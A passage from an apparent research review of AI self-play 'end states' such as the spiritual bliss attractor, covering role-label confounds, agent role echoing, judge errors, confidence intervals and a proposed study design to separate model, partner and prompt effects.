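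The swapped labels also caused the disputes in Zhang's runs over which instance was really Claude. How a dispute ended depended on the model:

| Model | How the dispute ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | In one run, an instance gave in after two exchanges and played a human from then on | Nearly identical statements that it had no new questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Neither gave in, but both agreed to stop talking | Dozens of farewells |
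| Claude Opus 4.6 | Both accepted that they were probably two AIs | Fun facts, a debate about hot dogs and jokes for the human operator, then farewells |

The harness raised the question of who was Claude, and the models responded to it differently. A researcher who saw only the Opus 4.6 transcripts might conclude that the model is preoccupied with its identity, but the labels had forced it to address the subject. In one run, Zhang told each of the two instances that it was the only real Claude and that an impostor would claim otherwise, so an identity dispute in that run is very little evidence about the model.

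Telling the speakers that they are both AIs would remove the confusion, but it would also make AI experience an obvious topic. A better control keeps the framing fixed and changes the labels, for instance by giving each instance the whole conversation as a script with neutral names. If the identity dispute or the circular offers of help then disappear, the labels were responsible.

Giving one speaker the role of a user is another possible control, but the role may not last. Jeong and colleagues looked for the user role inside Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and subtracted its average internal activity for the assistant's view from that for the user's. Pushing the model along the resulting direction made its messages shorter and more casual. Activity along this direction weakened as long simulated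 conversations went on. This is consistent with the MATS researchers' finding that a user role did not prevent escalation and endless farewells, although nobody has measured the direction in those runs.

### How often agents swap roles

Role confusion is easiest to count when the speakers have different jobs. Shekkizhar and colleagues report the most detailed rates, from experiments with customer and seller agents. In one hotel booking, the seller confirmed a reservation for "Mr. Smith". The customer, which had just given that name as its own, then confirmed the reservation back to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you". Each agent had a tool for ending the conversation, so this kind of echoing can occur even when the harness lets the speakers stop.

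The rates varied greatly by model and setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every type of sale. GPT-4o did so in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain deals, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. In doctor–patient consultations, most models never echoed, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 30%. Models playing customers lost their role more often than models playing sellers, as one would expect if post-training mostly teaches models to provide a service.

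These figures depend heavily on the judge. On the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o labeled 28.0% as echoing and GPT-4.1 labeled 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o for the main results, so their rates may be too low. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 91.1% of the time, but the published results imply that it missed echoing in about 4% of the conversations it labeled echo-free. This makes GPT-5's low rates hard to distinguish from the judge's errors.

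Conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, slightly more than the 8.7 for those without. Length may encourage echoing, but a longer conversation also offers more chances to echo, and these averages can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare the chance of echoing first appearing at each turn, among conversations that reached that turn without any.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three remedies that could also serve as controls in self-play:

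- **Stronger instructions.** They told the customer to represent only the customer's interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to echo at about the same rate.
- **More reasoning.** Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and extra reasoning effort made no difference.
- **A declared role.** Each agent had to state its role in a separate field before writing its message, and the harness passed on only the message. Echoing fell to about 9%, but this test left out the Gemini 2.5 models for technical reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had been the worst offender.

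The separate field is the most useful of these for studying end states, because it reminds a speaker of its role without changing what its partner reads. If the spiritual bliss state persisted when each instance had to state who it was in that field before every message, confusion about roles would be an unlikely cause. That result wouldn't rule out imitation of the partner's tone, which can happen even when both speakers remember their roles.

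### Template leaks and unreliable records

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried a fourth remedy, which failed. Every few turns, they added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of its last message in the stored history. The agent then began to write the reminder itself, including the heading, in messages to its partner. A model imitates its earlier messages, so text that the harness inserts there can reappear in later replies and look like the model's own tendency. Researchers can catch such leaks by searching the raw replies for role labels and other text that only the harness should produce.

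A leak of this kind may explain one of the stranger endings in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. In a run with Claude Opus 4.5, one instance announced that it had been the human facilitator all along. A reader who checked the transcripts noticed that this message began with a label that Claude models often report seeing before a user's turn, then a note that the conversation had finished. The previous message had suggested that everything was complete. The reader proposed that the model had stopped replying as a speaker and had continued the transcript as a document, writing the next human turn itself. The two instances were still discussing the claim when the run reached its 30-turn limit, so it may have been a passing slip rather than an attractor state.

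One of the post's authors replied that the leaked label was a plausible explanation and that the claim had appeared only once, in fairly few runs. The author had also pasted the conversation into another interface and asked the model whether it had been human. It said yes, but when told to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude. The author thought this looked more like role-play than a real belief. The first answer adds little evidence, since the claim was already in the conversation and the model may have stayed consistent with it. Rerunning the conversation perhaps 50 times from just before the slip would show how often the label appears and whether the claim ever occurs without it.

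The same reader raised a more serious doubt about whether the Claude Opus 4.5 runs had used the stated system prompt. The published code contained another prompt that was switched off, and the reader suspected that the runs had used it instead. The author's reply didn't address this.

Zhang's runs offer some support for the suspicion. Under the stated prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 needed several turns to work out that its partner was another AI, and the Sonnet models argued about it. But Zhang didn't test Opus 4.5 and used a different opening. The excerpt in the MATS post is also inconclusive, because the first speaker ends by asking "What's on your mind?", as it might ask any user. If the runs did use the other prompt, the model's interest in its own experience could be partly due to the framing, and comparing it with models that had the plain prompt would be unfair. Anyone with a log of the requests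 the harness sent could quickly check which prompt the runs used.

### Farewells that resemble spiritual silence

Even with an accurate transcript, an inability to stop can be miscoded as a theme. In the scheme Lopez-Sola and colleagues used, the last phase, "symbolic compression", means very short messages, symbols, blank space and little ordinary prose. Two assistants stuck on "Goodbye" and a waving emoji fit much of that description. The team therefore accepted the label only if a run had four consecutive windows at phase 4 or higher before the final block of identical messages. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified these windows, which were 14 messages long and started two messages apart. A run that failed the test received the highest phase it had sustained for four windows.

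This rules out a conversation that goes straight from spreadsheet advice to identical goodbyes, but it is less strict than it sounds. Four windows cover 20 messages, but all four contain the same eight. Eight unusually warm messages in a row might therefore be enough to raise every window's score.

The threshold is also low for this purpose. Phase 4 is gratitude, and its key terms include "appreciate" and "meaningful", which are common in polite farewells. The MATS researchers printed an OLMo conversation in which the speakers kept wishing each other peaceful tides and guiding stars. The wording changed slightly each time, so the rule wouldn't set those messages aside as a final block, and a judge could easily place them in phase 4 or 5. Phase 5 also counts as spiritual bliss, but the rule doesn't check it. The published examples from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B both ended in phase 5.

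Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with notes of gratitude and silence in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' example, and with thumbs-up signs and "[No response]" in Zhang's harness. Both endings are compressed, but only the first has spiritual content. A clearer coding scheme would record leave-taking separately and take the theme from the messages before the first goodbye. It could then label a run "spiritual, then repeated farewells" or "practical, then repeated farewells".

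### Reply limits and providers

Lopez-Sola and colleagues limited replies to 400 tokens on Anthropic's API and set no limit elsewhere. They used that API for some of their work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but reached Claude Haiku 4.5 through OpenRouter, so the limit may partly explain why the two models' conversations ended differently under identical prompts. The limit can cut a long reply off mid-sentence and leave the partner to respond to a fragment, though it can't produce a one-word message.

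They also left settings such as temperature at each provider's default, so an apparent difference between models could come from different defaults. Shekkizhar and colleagues used one type of interface for OpenAI's models and another for everyone else's, which creates a similar problem. Running one model through two providers with the same explicit settings would show how much this matters.

### What a paper should publish

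The MATS researchers published their code and transcripts, which allowed a reader to question their system prompt. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published excerpts without the input each instance received, so outsiders can't tell what first identified the partner as an AI. Reruns can't always fill such gaps, because providers withdraw models. For example, Qwen3 235B became unavailable to Lopez-Sola and colleagues in October 2026, before they had run one of their safety tests on it.

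A study of end states should publish the following, with the messages saved from the requests themselves and not reconstructed from a settings file:

| Material | What it allows readers to check |
|---|---|
| The exact list of messages sent for each reply, with the system prompt and role labels | Whether the stated prompt was in use and what each speaker knew |
| Raw replies, including blank ones and invisible characters | Template leaks and attempts to stay silent |
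| The stopping rule, including whether speakers could leave and who saw the signal | Endings that come from forced replies |
| All tools and their descriptions, even if no model used them | Hints that the conversation was a test or ought to end |
| Model version, provider, dates, temperature, reply limit and the reason each reply ended | Cut-off messages and differences between providers |
| Any message that a person wrote or edited | Changes of direction that didn't come from a model |
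| Every transcript, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether the printed examples are typical |
| The judge's instructions, and its labels before and after any correction | Farewells counted as spiritual content |

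## How many runs are needed, and what interval should a reported frequency carry?

Claude Opus 4.1 reached the spiritual bliss state in 32% of its 200 runs, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different share. The 32% is an estimate of the true rate, which is the share of all possible runs under the same conditions that would end in that state. The usual formulas for a confidence interval around the true rate assume that the runs are independent and that the judge sorting the transcripts makes no mistakes. Studies of self-play often violate both assumptions.

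### One run, one outcome

Each run supplies one observation, however long it is, because it either ends in the state or doesn't. Turns within a run aren't independent. Once two instances are trading emojis, the next message will almost certainly be another emoji, so later turns add very little information about how often conversations reach that state. Two hundred runs of 30 turns contain 6,000 turns, and treating these as independent would make the interval around 32% too narrow, at 31–33%.

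When Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether dialogue had changed the models' survey answers, they avoided this mistake by treating each dialogue as one unit. Scoring both speakers doesn't double the sample either, since both have read the same conversation. An analysis that needs separate scores, as mixed-play does, should keep the two scores from each run paired.

### Intervals for independent runs

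The textbook 95% interval for a share p observed in n runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If all five runs in a study reach the state, the square root in the textbook formula is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though five runs leave the true rate uncertain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this and other kinds of interval on small samples by simulating thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

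They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that candidate rate and not from the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For five runs out of five, the centre is (1 + 0.384) ÷ 1.768 = 0.783 and the half-width is 0.217, so the interval runs from 57% to 100%. Here are the intervals for some of the results described earlier, if the runs were independent:

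| Result | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zen endings at OLMo's last listed checkpoint | 4 of 5 | 38–96% |
| Spiritual bliss in DeepSeek V4 Flash after "Hello!" | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| Repetition between two base models | 35 of 50 | 56–81% |
| Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4.1 | 64 of 200 | 26–39% |
| Circular talk about ending in Claude Mythos Preview | 110 of 200 | 48–62% |
| "Consciousness" somewhere in a Claude Opus 4 run | 200 of 200 | 98–100% |

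A state that appears in five out of five runs could still be one that appears only slightly more often than not. Other methods give somewhat different lower limits for so few runs. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 48%, and the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts at 54%. By any of these methods, five runs are enough to distinguish a common ending from a rare one, but not to measure its frequency.

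### When no run reaches the state

Anthropic found that the spiritual bliss pattern disappeared from its later models. If none of a model's 200 runs ended in that pattern, the true rate could still be above zero, because a rare ending can fail to appear by chance.

If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 200 runs with no cases, the bound is 1.5%. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the same result reaches 1.9%.

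Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to show how large a safety test must be for a result with no failures to be informative. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials. A state that occurs in 1% of runs would go unobserved in about 13% of studies with 200 runs each.

Small samples are much worse at establishing absence. An ending with a true rate of 20% would not appear in any of five runs about a third of the time. The rule of three is too crude for a sample this small, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 45%, so an ending that never appears in five runs may still be fairly common.

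### Runs that share an opening prompt

Runs from the same opening prompt tend to resemble each other, because whatever a phrasing encourages, it encourages in every run that uses it. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if the prompts make no difference and 1 if all the runs from a given prompt end the same way. With m runs per prompt,

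design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of runs = actual number of runs ÷ design effect

Suppose the 200 Claude Opus 4.1 runs came from five phrasings, 40 runs each, and ρ was 0.2. The design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 200 runs would be about as informative as 23 independent runs. The interval around 32% would widen from 26–39% to 17–53%.

The value of 0.2 is illustrative, since the self-play studies don't report one. It would mean that the rate of bliss varied between phrasings with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so some phrasings might produce bliss in a tenth of runs and others in half. Five close paraphrases would probably vary less, but openings as different as a greeting and an arithmetic problem could vary far more, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

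Measurements from other tasks suggest that a correlation of 0.2 is plausible. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the correlation within prompts was 0.258. The 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculated standard errors for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine.

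#### More prompts or more runs per prompt

With ρ at 0.2 and an observed rate of 32%, the way researchers divide their runs among prompts matters more than the total:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Effective runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 23 | 17–53% |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 25 | 17–52% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 22–43% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 125 | 24–41% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 26–39% |

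Ten times as many runs from the same five prompts narrow the interval by about one percentage point. Five prompts can give no more information than 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 independent runs, however many times each is run, because extra runs average out the chance variation within each prompt but not the variation due to which five prompts were chosen.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. It makes runs from one prompt agree more, but Miller shows that the variation can move from within prompts to between them. In his example, answers to true-or-false questions become fully predictable at temperature zero, and the variance between questions triples.

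One run per prompt gives the narrowest interval for the average rate, but it can't separate the effect of a prompt from chance. Maiti and colleagues ran each of their 50 opening sentences once, so nobody can tell whether the 15 conversations that avoided repetition did so because of unusual openings or by chance. If runs from the same kind of source were correlated, with a ρ of 0.1 within each of the five kinds, the interval for their 70% repetition rate would widen from 56–81% to 51–84%. A design with perhaps 50 prompts and four runs each is somewhat less precise, but it lets researchers estimate how much the prompts matter.

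#### Why five prompts are too few

The interval of 17–53% assumes that ρ is known. Researchers have to estimate it from the data, and five prompts give only five rates to compare. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between five prompts runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated ratings, where four prompts gave an estimated variance of 0.053 with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for a rating task.

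A rough remedy is to calculate one rate per prompt and treat the five rates as the data. With so few values, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, which widens the interval in the example to 5–59%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for clustering were too small when there was little data. The only method that worked well in their clustered simulations was a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own rate and estimated the average rate and the spread between clusters together. It produces wider intervals because it allows for uncertainty about that spread.

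#### Fixed and random prompts

If a researcher wants to know only how often a model reaches bliss under those five exact phrasings, the differences between prompts aren't a source of error, and 26–39% is a reasonable interval. Statisticians would call the prompts *fixed*. But most readers will take the result as a claim about open invitations in general, and for that claim the prompts are *random*, a sample from the many phrasings the researcher could have used.

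It is a mistake to treat a sample of prompts as fixed and then generalise beyond it. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces this warning to the psychologist Clark, who called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. In a thought experiment the paper retells, two researchers each choose different nouns and verbs and compare them on a language task. Both find a significant difference between nouns and verbs, but in opposite directions. Both results may be correct for the words chosen, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Two self-play studies could likewise produce conflicting results about a model if each used its own handful of prompts.

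The reverse mistake is to run each prompt once and attribute every difference to the prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this confuses the effect of a prompt with the ordinary variation between samples. A *mixed-effects model* separates the two. For end states it could take the form

log-odds of the end state = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the prompt

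where the analysis estimates each model's effect individually but treats the prompt effects as draws from a distribution. If the openings fall into categories such as sums and small talk, the formula needs one random term for the category and another for the individual opening. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that leaving out the second term discards the advantage of giving every model the same items.

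No formula can correct for a lack of variety in the prompts. Kishore notes that near-identical paraphrases hide the effect of wording. The five prompts in the MATS comparison are similar, so they could yield a small ρ and a narrow interval, but that interval would apply only to close variants of one invitation.

### Comparing two conditions

To find out whether a new partner, prompt or model changes an end state, researchers need an interval for the difference between two rates. For separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

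√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. This is always smaller than SE₁ + SE₂, so checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test. Suppose that one model reaches a state in 55% of 200 runs and another in 44%. Their intervals, 48–62% and 37–51%, overlap. Yet the interval for the difference is 1 to 21 percentage points, which excludes zero.

A sizeable gap can also be inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in single emojis in 66% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 57%. With 200 independent runs each, the interval for the difference extends from just below zero to about 19 percentage points, so these figures don't establish that Sonnet ends this way more often.

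#### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 60% from 40% takes 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 runs per condition. Distinguishing 50% from 40% takes about 385. With five runs per condition, a study would detect the difference between 60% and 40% only about one time in twenty, so finding no difference would be almost no evidence that the rates are equal.

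These are effective runs. If each condition had its own set of prompts and ρ were 0.2, 38 prompts per condition with four runs each would give 95 effective runs, but five prompts per condition could not, however many times each was run.

Using the same prompts in both conditions is much more efficient, because the effect of a phrasing that encourages bliss in both models largely cancels in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* points out that the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction here, because shared prompts make a comparison between models more precise. A suitable test shuffles the outcomes among the models within each prompt and counts how often the shuffled data produce a difference as large as the real one. The number of prompts still limits how far the result generalises, since a phrasing might encourage bliss in one model and discourage it in the other.

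The fall from 64 bliss runs to none across Claude generations remains statistically significant even after a severe correction. If each set of 200 runs counted as only 23, the comparison would be roughly seven cases against zero, with a p-value of about 0.009 under Fisher's exact test.

For very small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that one rate exceeds the other. DeepSeek V4 Flash had five bliss runs out of five after a greeting and none out of three after a sum. Assuming every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the greeting has the higher rate is 99.5%. This result applies only to the particular greeting and sum used, and extending it to greetings and sums in general would require testing many of each.

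#### Testing many end states

Researchers can count many features of a transcript, including emojis, farewells, Sanskrit, silence and talk about consciousness. If they test 20 independent features at the 5% level and none really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair among seven models requires 21 tests for each feature.

The Holm correction, which Lopez-Sola and colleagues used for their survey results, controls this risk. With k tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value of about 0.05 for the zen endings in OLMo would not remain significant after correction for even two tests. Tukey's method is another option when comparing every pair of models, although *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on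 a Shared Evaluation* notes that it is only approximate in a mixed-effects model.

A correction can't account for tests that nobody recorded. Someone who reads the transcripts, notices that one model often mentions tides, and then tests for tides has already informally compared tides with every other theme that might have stood out. It is better to use half the runs to define the end states and the other half to count them.

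### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

All these intervals assume that the labels are right. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true bliss runs that it labels as bliss, and its *specificity* is the share of other runs that it correctly labels as something else. Researchers can estimate both by having people label a sample of the transcripts. The corrected rate is then

(reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

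If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reports bliss in 32% of runs, the corrected rate is (0.32 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 27.5%. The interval also has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the error rates came from 50 runs that humans labelled as bliss and 50 labelled as not bliss, the interval for the 200 runs would be 14–38%, about twice as wide as the uncorrected 26–39%. Beyond a certain point, labelling more transcripts by hand narrows the interval more than collecting more runs does.

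Lee and colleagues also show that when the two error rates are equal, a judge overstates the frequency of states that occur in fewer than half of runs and understates the frequency of more common ones. A judge with 90% specificity would find bliss in a tenth of runs even if it never occurred. If such a judge had produced the 13% figure for the audits of Claude Opus 4, the corrected rate would be about 4%.

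*Catching One in Five* (2026) explains that the correction fails when the reported rate is zero, and that a count of zero from an automatic judge can't bound the true rate without human labels. If those labels showed that the judge caught only one bliss run in five, the upper bound for 0 of 200 would rise from 1.5% to about 7.5%. This is relevant to the later Claude models because Anthropic's newer bliss category is narrower than its original description. People could check for missed bliss runs by reading a random sample of the runs that the judge classified as something else.

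Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Varying the judge's prompt and using judges from several developers help more, as Kishore's simulation also showed. But several judges can share a bias. In the same simulation, all the judges favoured longer answers, and none of the standard agreement checks detected it.

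Comparing models requires the judge's error rates for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge was far better at marking biology answers from one model than from another, and that using the same correction for both could reverse the sign of a comparison. A judge might similarly recognise Claude's Sanskrit but miss another model's version of the same ending. Suppose two models each reach bliss in 40% of runs, and the judge's specificity is 95% for both, but its sensitivity is 90% for the first and 60% for the second. Correcting both with the first model's error rates would give 40% and 26%, a difference due entirely to the judge.

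Researchers can use a bootstrap to account for both clustering and judging errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for judgements about pairs of reviews of the same scientific papers. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws whole papers at random with replacement, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions, and recalculates the corrected rate. A self-play study would resample opening prompts instead of papers, but with only five prompts the bootstrap would still understate the uncertainty.

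### Models with shared ancestry

Some claims are about language models in general, such as the claim that spiritual bliss reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself. The sample size for such a claim is the number of models tested, so more runs of the same models don't increase it. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study, 21 of 30 runs reached bliss. Treating those runs as independent gives an interval of 52–83%, but most of the variation was between models. Four of the seven models tested usually reached bliss, which gives an interval of 25–84% when each model counts once.

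Even that interval is too narrow if the models aren't independent draws, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, because the models share training data and recipes. Developers train on much of the same web text and use similar post-training methods, and models from one company may have even more in common. Biologists face a similar problem with related species, since several may share a trait only because they inherited it from one ancestor. If several models learned to write mystical dialogue from the same texts, their agreement would be much weaker evidence for a general law of conversation than it appears.

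*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) measured this dependence between models on a different task, in which five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of votes per package was about three times what it would have been if the models had voted independently. The five models were therefore worth about 1.6 independent ones by the design-effect formula. The figure for end states could be higher or lower, and a handful of models is too few to estimate it well.

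Shared training doesn't affect the interval for a single named model. Researchers can estimate how often Claude Opus 4.1 reaches the spiritual bliss state without assuming anything about related models. But if Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 both end conversations in single emojis, their shared training may explain both results, which would then not be independent.

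## What single study could separate the explanations, and what would each result mean?

Most of the comparisons described so far change one part of a conversation at a time. A single study can make nearly all of them, because the opening, the framing and the stopping rule can vary within the same set of runs without adding runs.

### Which conversations to run

Estimating pair effects takes at least four models. A useful set would be Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 nano and OLMo 3.1. In the dialogues of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, the first two usually reached the spiritual bliss state and GPT-4.1 nano usually didn't. OLMo 3.1 is included because its developer also publishes the base model. Every model talks to itself and to each of the others. Only one speaker receives the opening prompt, so each mixed pair runs in both orders, which makes 16 pairings.

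Every pairing uses the same 48 openings, drawn at random from a pool that the experimenters publish in advance. There are eight each of practical requests, sums, small talk, encyclopaedia passages, fiction and philosophical questions. Three other choices vary between runs:

- whether the system prompt says that the partner is an AI
- whether the system prompt offers complete freedom
- whether a speaker may end the conversation

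These choices make eight combinations, one for each opening in a category. The assignment of combinations to openings shifts by one place from each pairing to the next, so every pairing gets six runs of each combination and every opening appears with all eight.

| Part of the study | Runs |
|---|---|
| 16 pairings, 48 openings each | 768 |
| Four models with a scripted partner | 192 |
| Four models writing alone (single-model continuation) | 192 |
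| OLMo's base model in a plain transcript | 48 |
| OLMo's assistant in the same plain transcript | 48 |
| **Total** | **1,248** |

The scripted partner says "go on" in a third of its runs, asks unrelated practical questions in another third, and recites encyclopaedia sentences in the rest. A model writing alone has no partner to describe, so its runs are comparable only with dialogues that don't describe the partner. The plain transcripts have an introductory line instead of a system prompt, and nobody can leave the conversation.

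When a speaker chooses to stop, the harness saves the conversation, deletes the stop signal and continues the conversation to 60 messages. Each such run has two outcomes, one at the chosen ending and one at full length.

The study is affordable, at about $520 in total if models charge an illustrative $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. With 200-token messages, a 60-message run costs about 41 cents. The models write 12,000 tokens but read about 354,000, because each reply requires reading the whole history again. Expensive models could raise the total several times over.

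### What to decide before seeing any data

The main outcome is whether a speaker ends in the spiritual bliss state. The judge reads that speaker's last five messages, not counting any that are blank or contain only a farewell or a single symbol. Stopping at the first goodbye could miss the state, because speakers who can't leave the conversation may say goodbye early and turn mystical afterwards.

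The judge sees neither the partner's messages nor the names of the models and conditions, and it can answer "other". A second judge from another developer labels the same passages, and people settle disagreements. People also label 100 passages from each model, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. At two minutes per passage, this takes about 13 hours.

"Appears" and "vanishes" need definitions too, or the experimenters could choose them to suit the results. One possible rule is that a state counts as present if the 95% interval for its rate lies wholly above 20%, absent if it lies wholly below, and undecided otherwise. In 48 independent runs, 16 or more cases would count as present and four or fewer as absent. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but that matters much less if nobody can change it later.

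The experimenters should publish these rules along with the analysis code and a short list of planned comparisons, to which they will apply the Holm correction. They can test the harness on about 40 pilot runs with openings from outside the pool, then discard those runs.

### The joint statistical model

The analysis predicts the *log-odds* of the end state, which for a rate p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean a rate of 50%, 2 means about 88% and −2 about 12%. For speaker i, partner j and opening k,

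log-odds = μ + S_i + P_j + D_ij + O_k + F + H + R

| Term | What it stands for | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall level | Do these models generally end this way? |
| S_i | Speaker | Does model i get there more often than others with the same partners? |
| P_j | Partner | Does model j bring its partners there? |
| D_ij | Pair | Does it take this particular pairing, such as two copies? |
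| O_k | Opening prompt | Does the ending depend on how the run began? |
| F | Framing | Does it matter that the prompt mentions an AI partner or offers freedom? |
| H | Harness | Does the option to leave change the ending? |
| R | Run | How much do two speakers share just because they are in one conversation? |

P_j has two extra values, one for the script and one for no partner. The plain-transcript runs need a separate analysis because their format differs.

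With self-play alone, S_i, P_i and D_ii always occur together, so no amount of data could separate them. Statisticians who study social networks have the same problem. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) explains that actor, partner and pair effects for whole households are identifiable only if the data include ties between households. Without those ties, the three effects combine into a single term.

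Repeated runs also matter. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (2025) separates the effects of speakers from those of pairs, using recorded phone calls in which many people spoke with several partners. But no two people spoke to each other more than once, so effects peculiar to a pair can't be separated from effects peculiar to their one call. Language models can repeat the conversation 48 times, which makes it possible to separate the two.

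The analysis also needs terms that let the effects of framing and the exit option differ by speaker, because a plain sum of terms can't represent a language model that reaches the state only when the prompt offers freedom. It should report percentages too, since adding 2 to the log-odds raises a rate from 12% to 50% but only from 88% to 98%. If a state never occurs in some condition, the estimate from an ordinary logistic regression can head towards minus infinity. A Bayesian version with priors that mildly limit the size of each effect avoids this.

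The scripted runs are also useful for a message-by-message analysis. *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads* (2025) sets out psychology's *actor–partner interdependence model*, which predicts a person's outcome from their own earlier state and their partner's:

Y_A = μ + a·X_A + p·X_B + error

If X is the spiritual content of each speaker's last message and Y is the spiritual content of A's next message, a and p correspond to s and p in the amplification equation. "Partner effect" in this literature means p, not the average behaviour that someone draws from others. In self-play, X_A and X_B rise together, so a regression can barely separate their effects. A script holds X_B near zero, so a can be estimated by itself. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) uses both of these psychological models to argue that an agent's messages depend on its relation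 to a particular partner as well as on its assigned role.

### What the study could detect, and what to cut

The exit option and the framing choices each divide the 768 dialogues in half, which is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points if the runs are independent. Comparisons of individual pairings are much less sensitive. With forced replies, model A has 24 runs with its copy and 48 with model B, so the study would reliably detect only a gap of about 35 points or more.

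If money is short, I would cut in this order:

1. The plain-transcript runs, unless the question is where in training the tendency arose. This saves 96 runs.
2. The runs in which models write alone, which saves 192.
3. The second order of each mixed pair, choosing the first speaker at random instead. This saves 288.
4. If only one model matters, the mixed pairs that don't include it (144 more runs) and the other models' scripted runs (another 144).

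That leaves 384 runs, costing about $160. They still include a complete two-by-two comparison between the model of interest and each of the other three. Removing the dull openings or the exit option would save nothing, because they vary within runs the study needs anyway.

### What each result would mean

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One model reaches the state with every partner, script and kind of opening, and other models rarely do | A broad tendency of that model |
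| It appears only in self-play | A pair effect: the model needs a copy, or a partner with the same habits |
| Every model reaches it when talking to model A | A's influence on its partners |
| One model reaches it only under open-ended framing | A tendency that the invitation brings out |
| All the models reach it, but only under open-ended framing | The framing, perhaps together with shared training |
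| It appears only after philosophical openings | Models carrying on with the subject they were given |
| It vanishes when runs may end, but returns after the harness deletes the stop signal | A late stage that conversations reach only if they have to continue |
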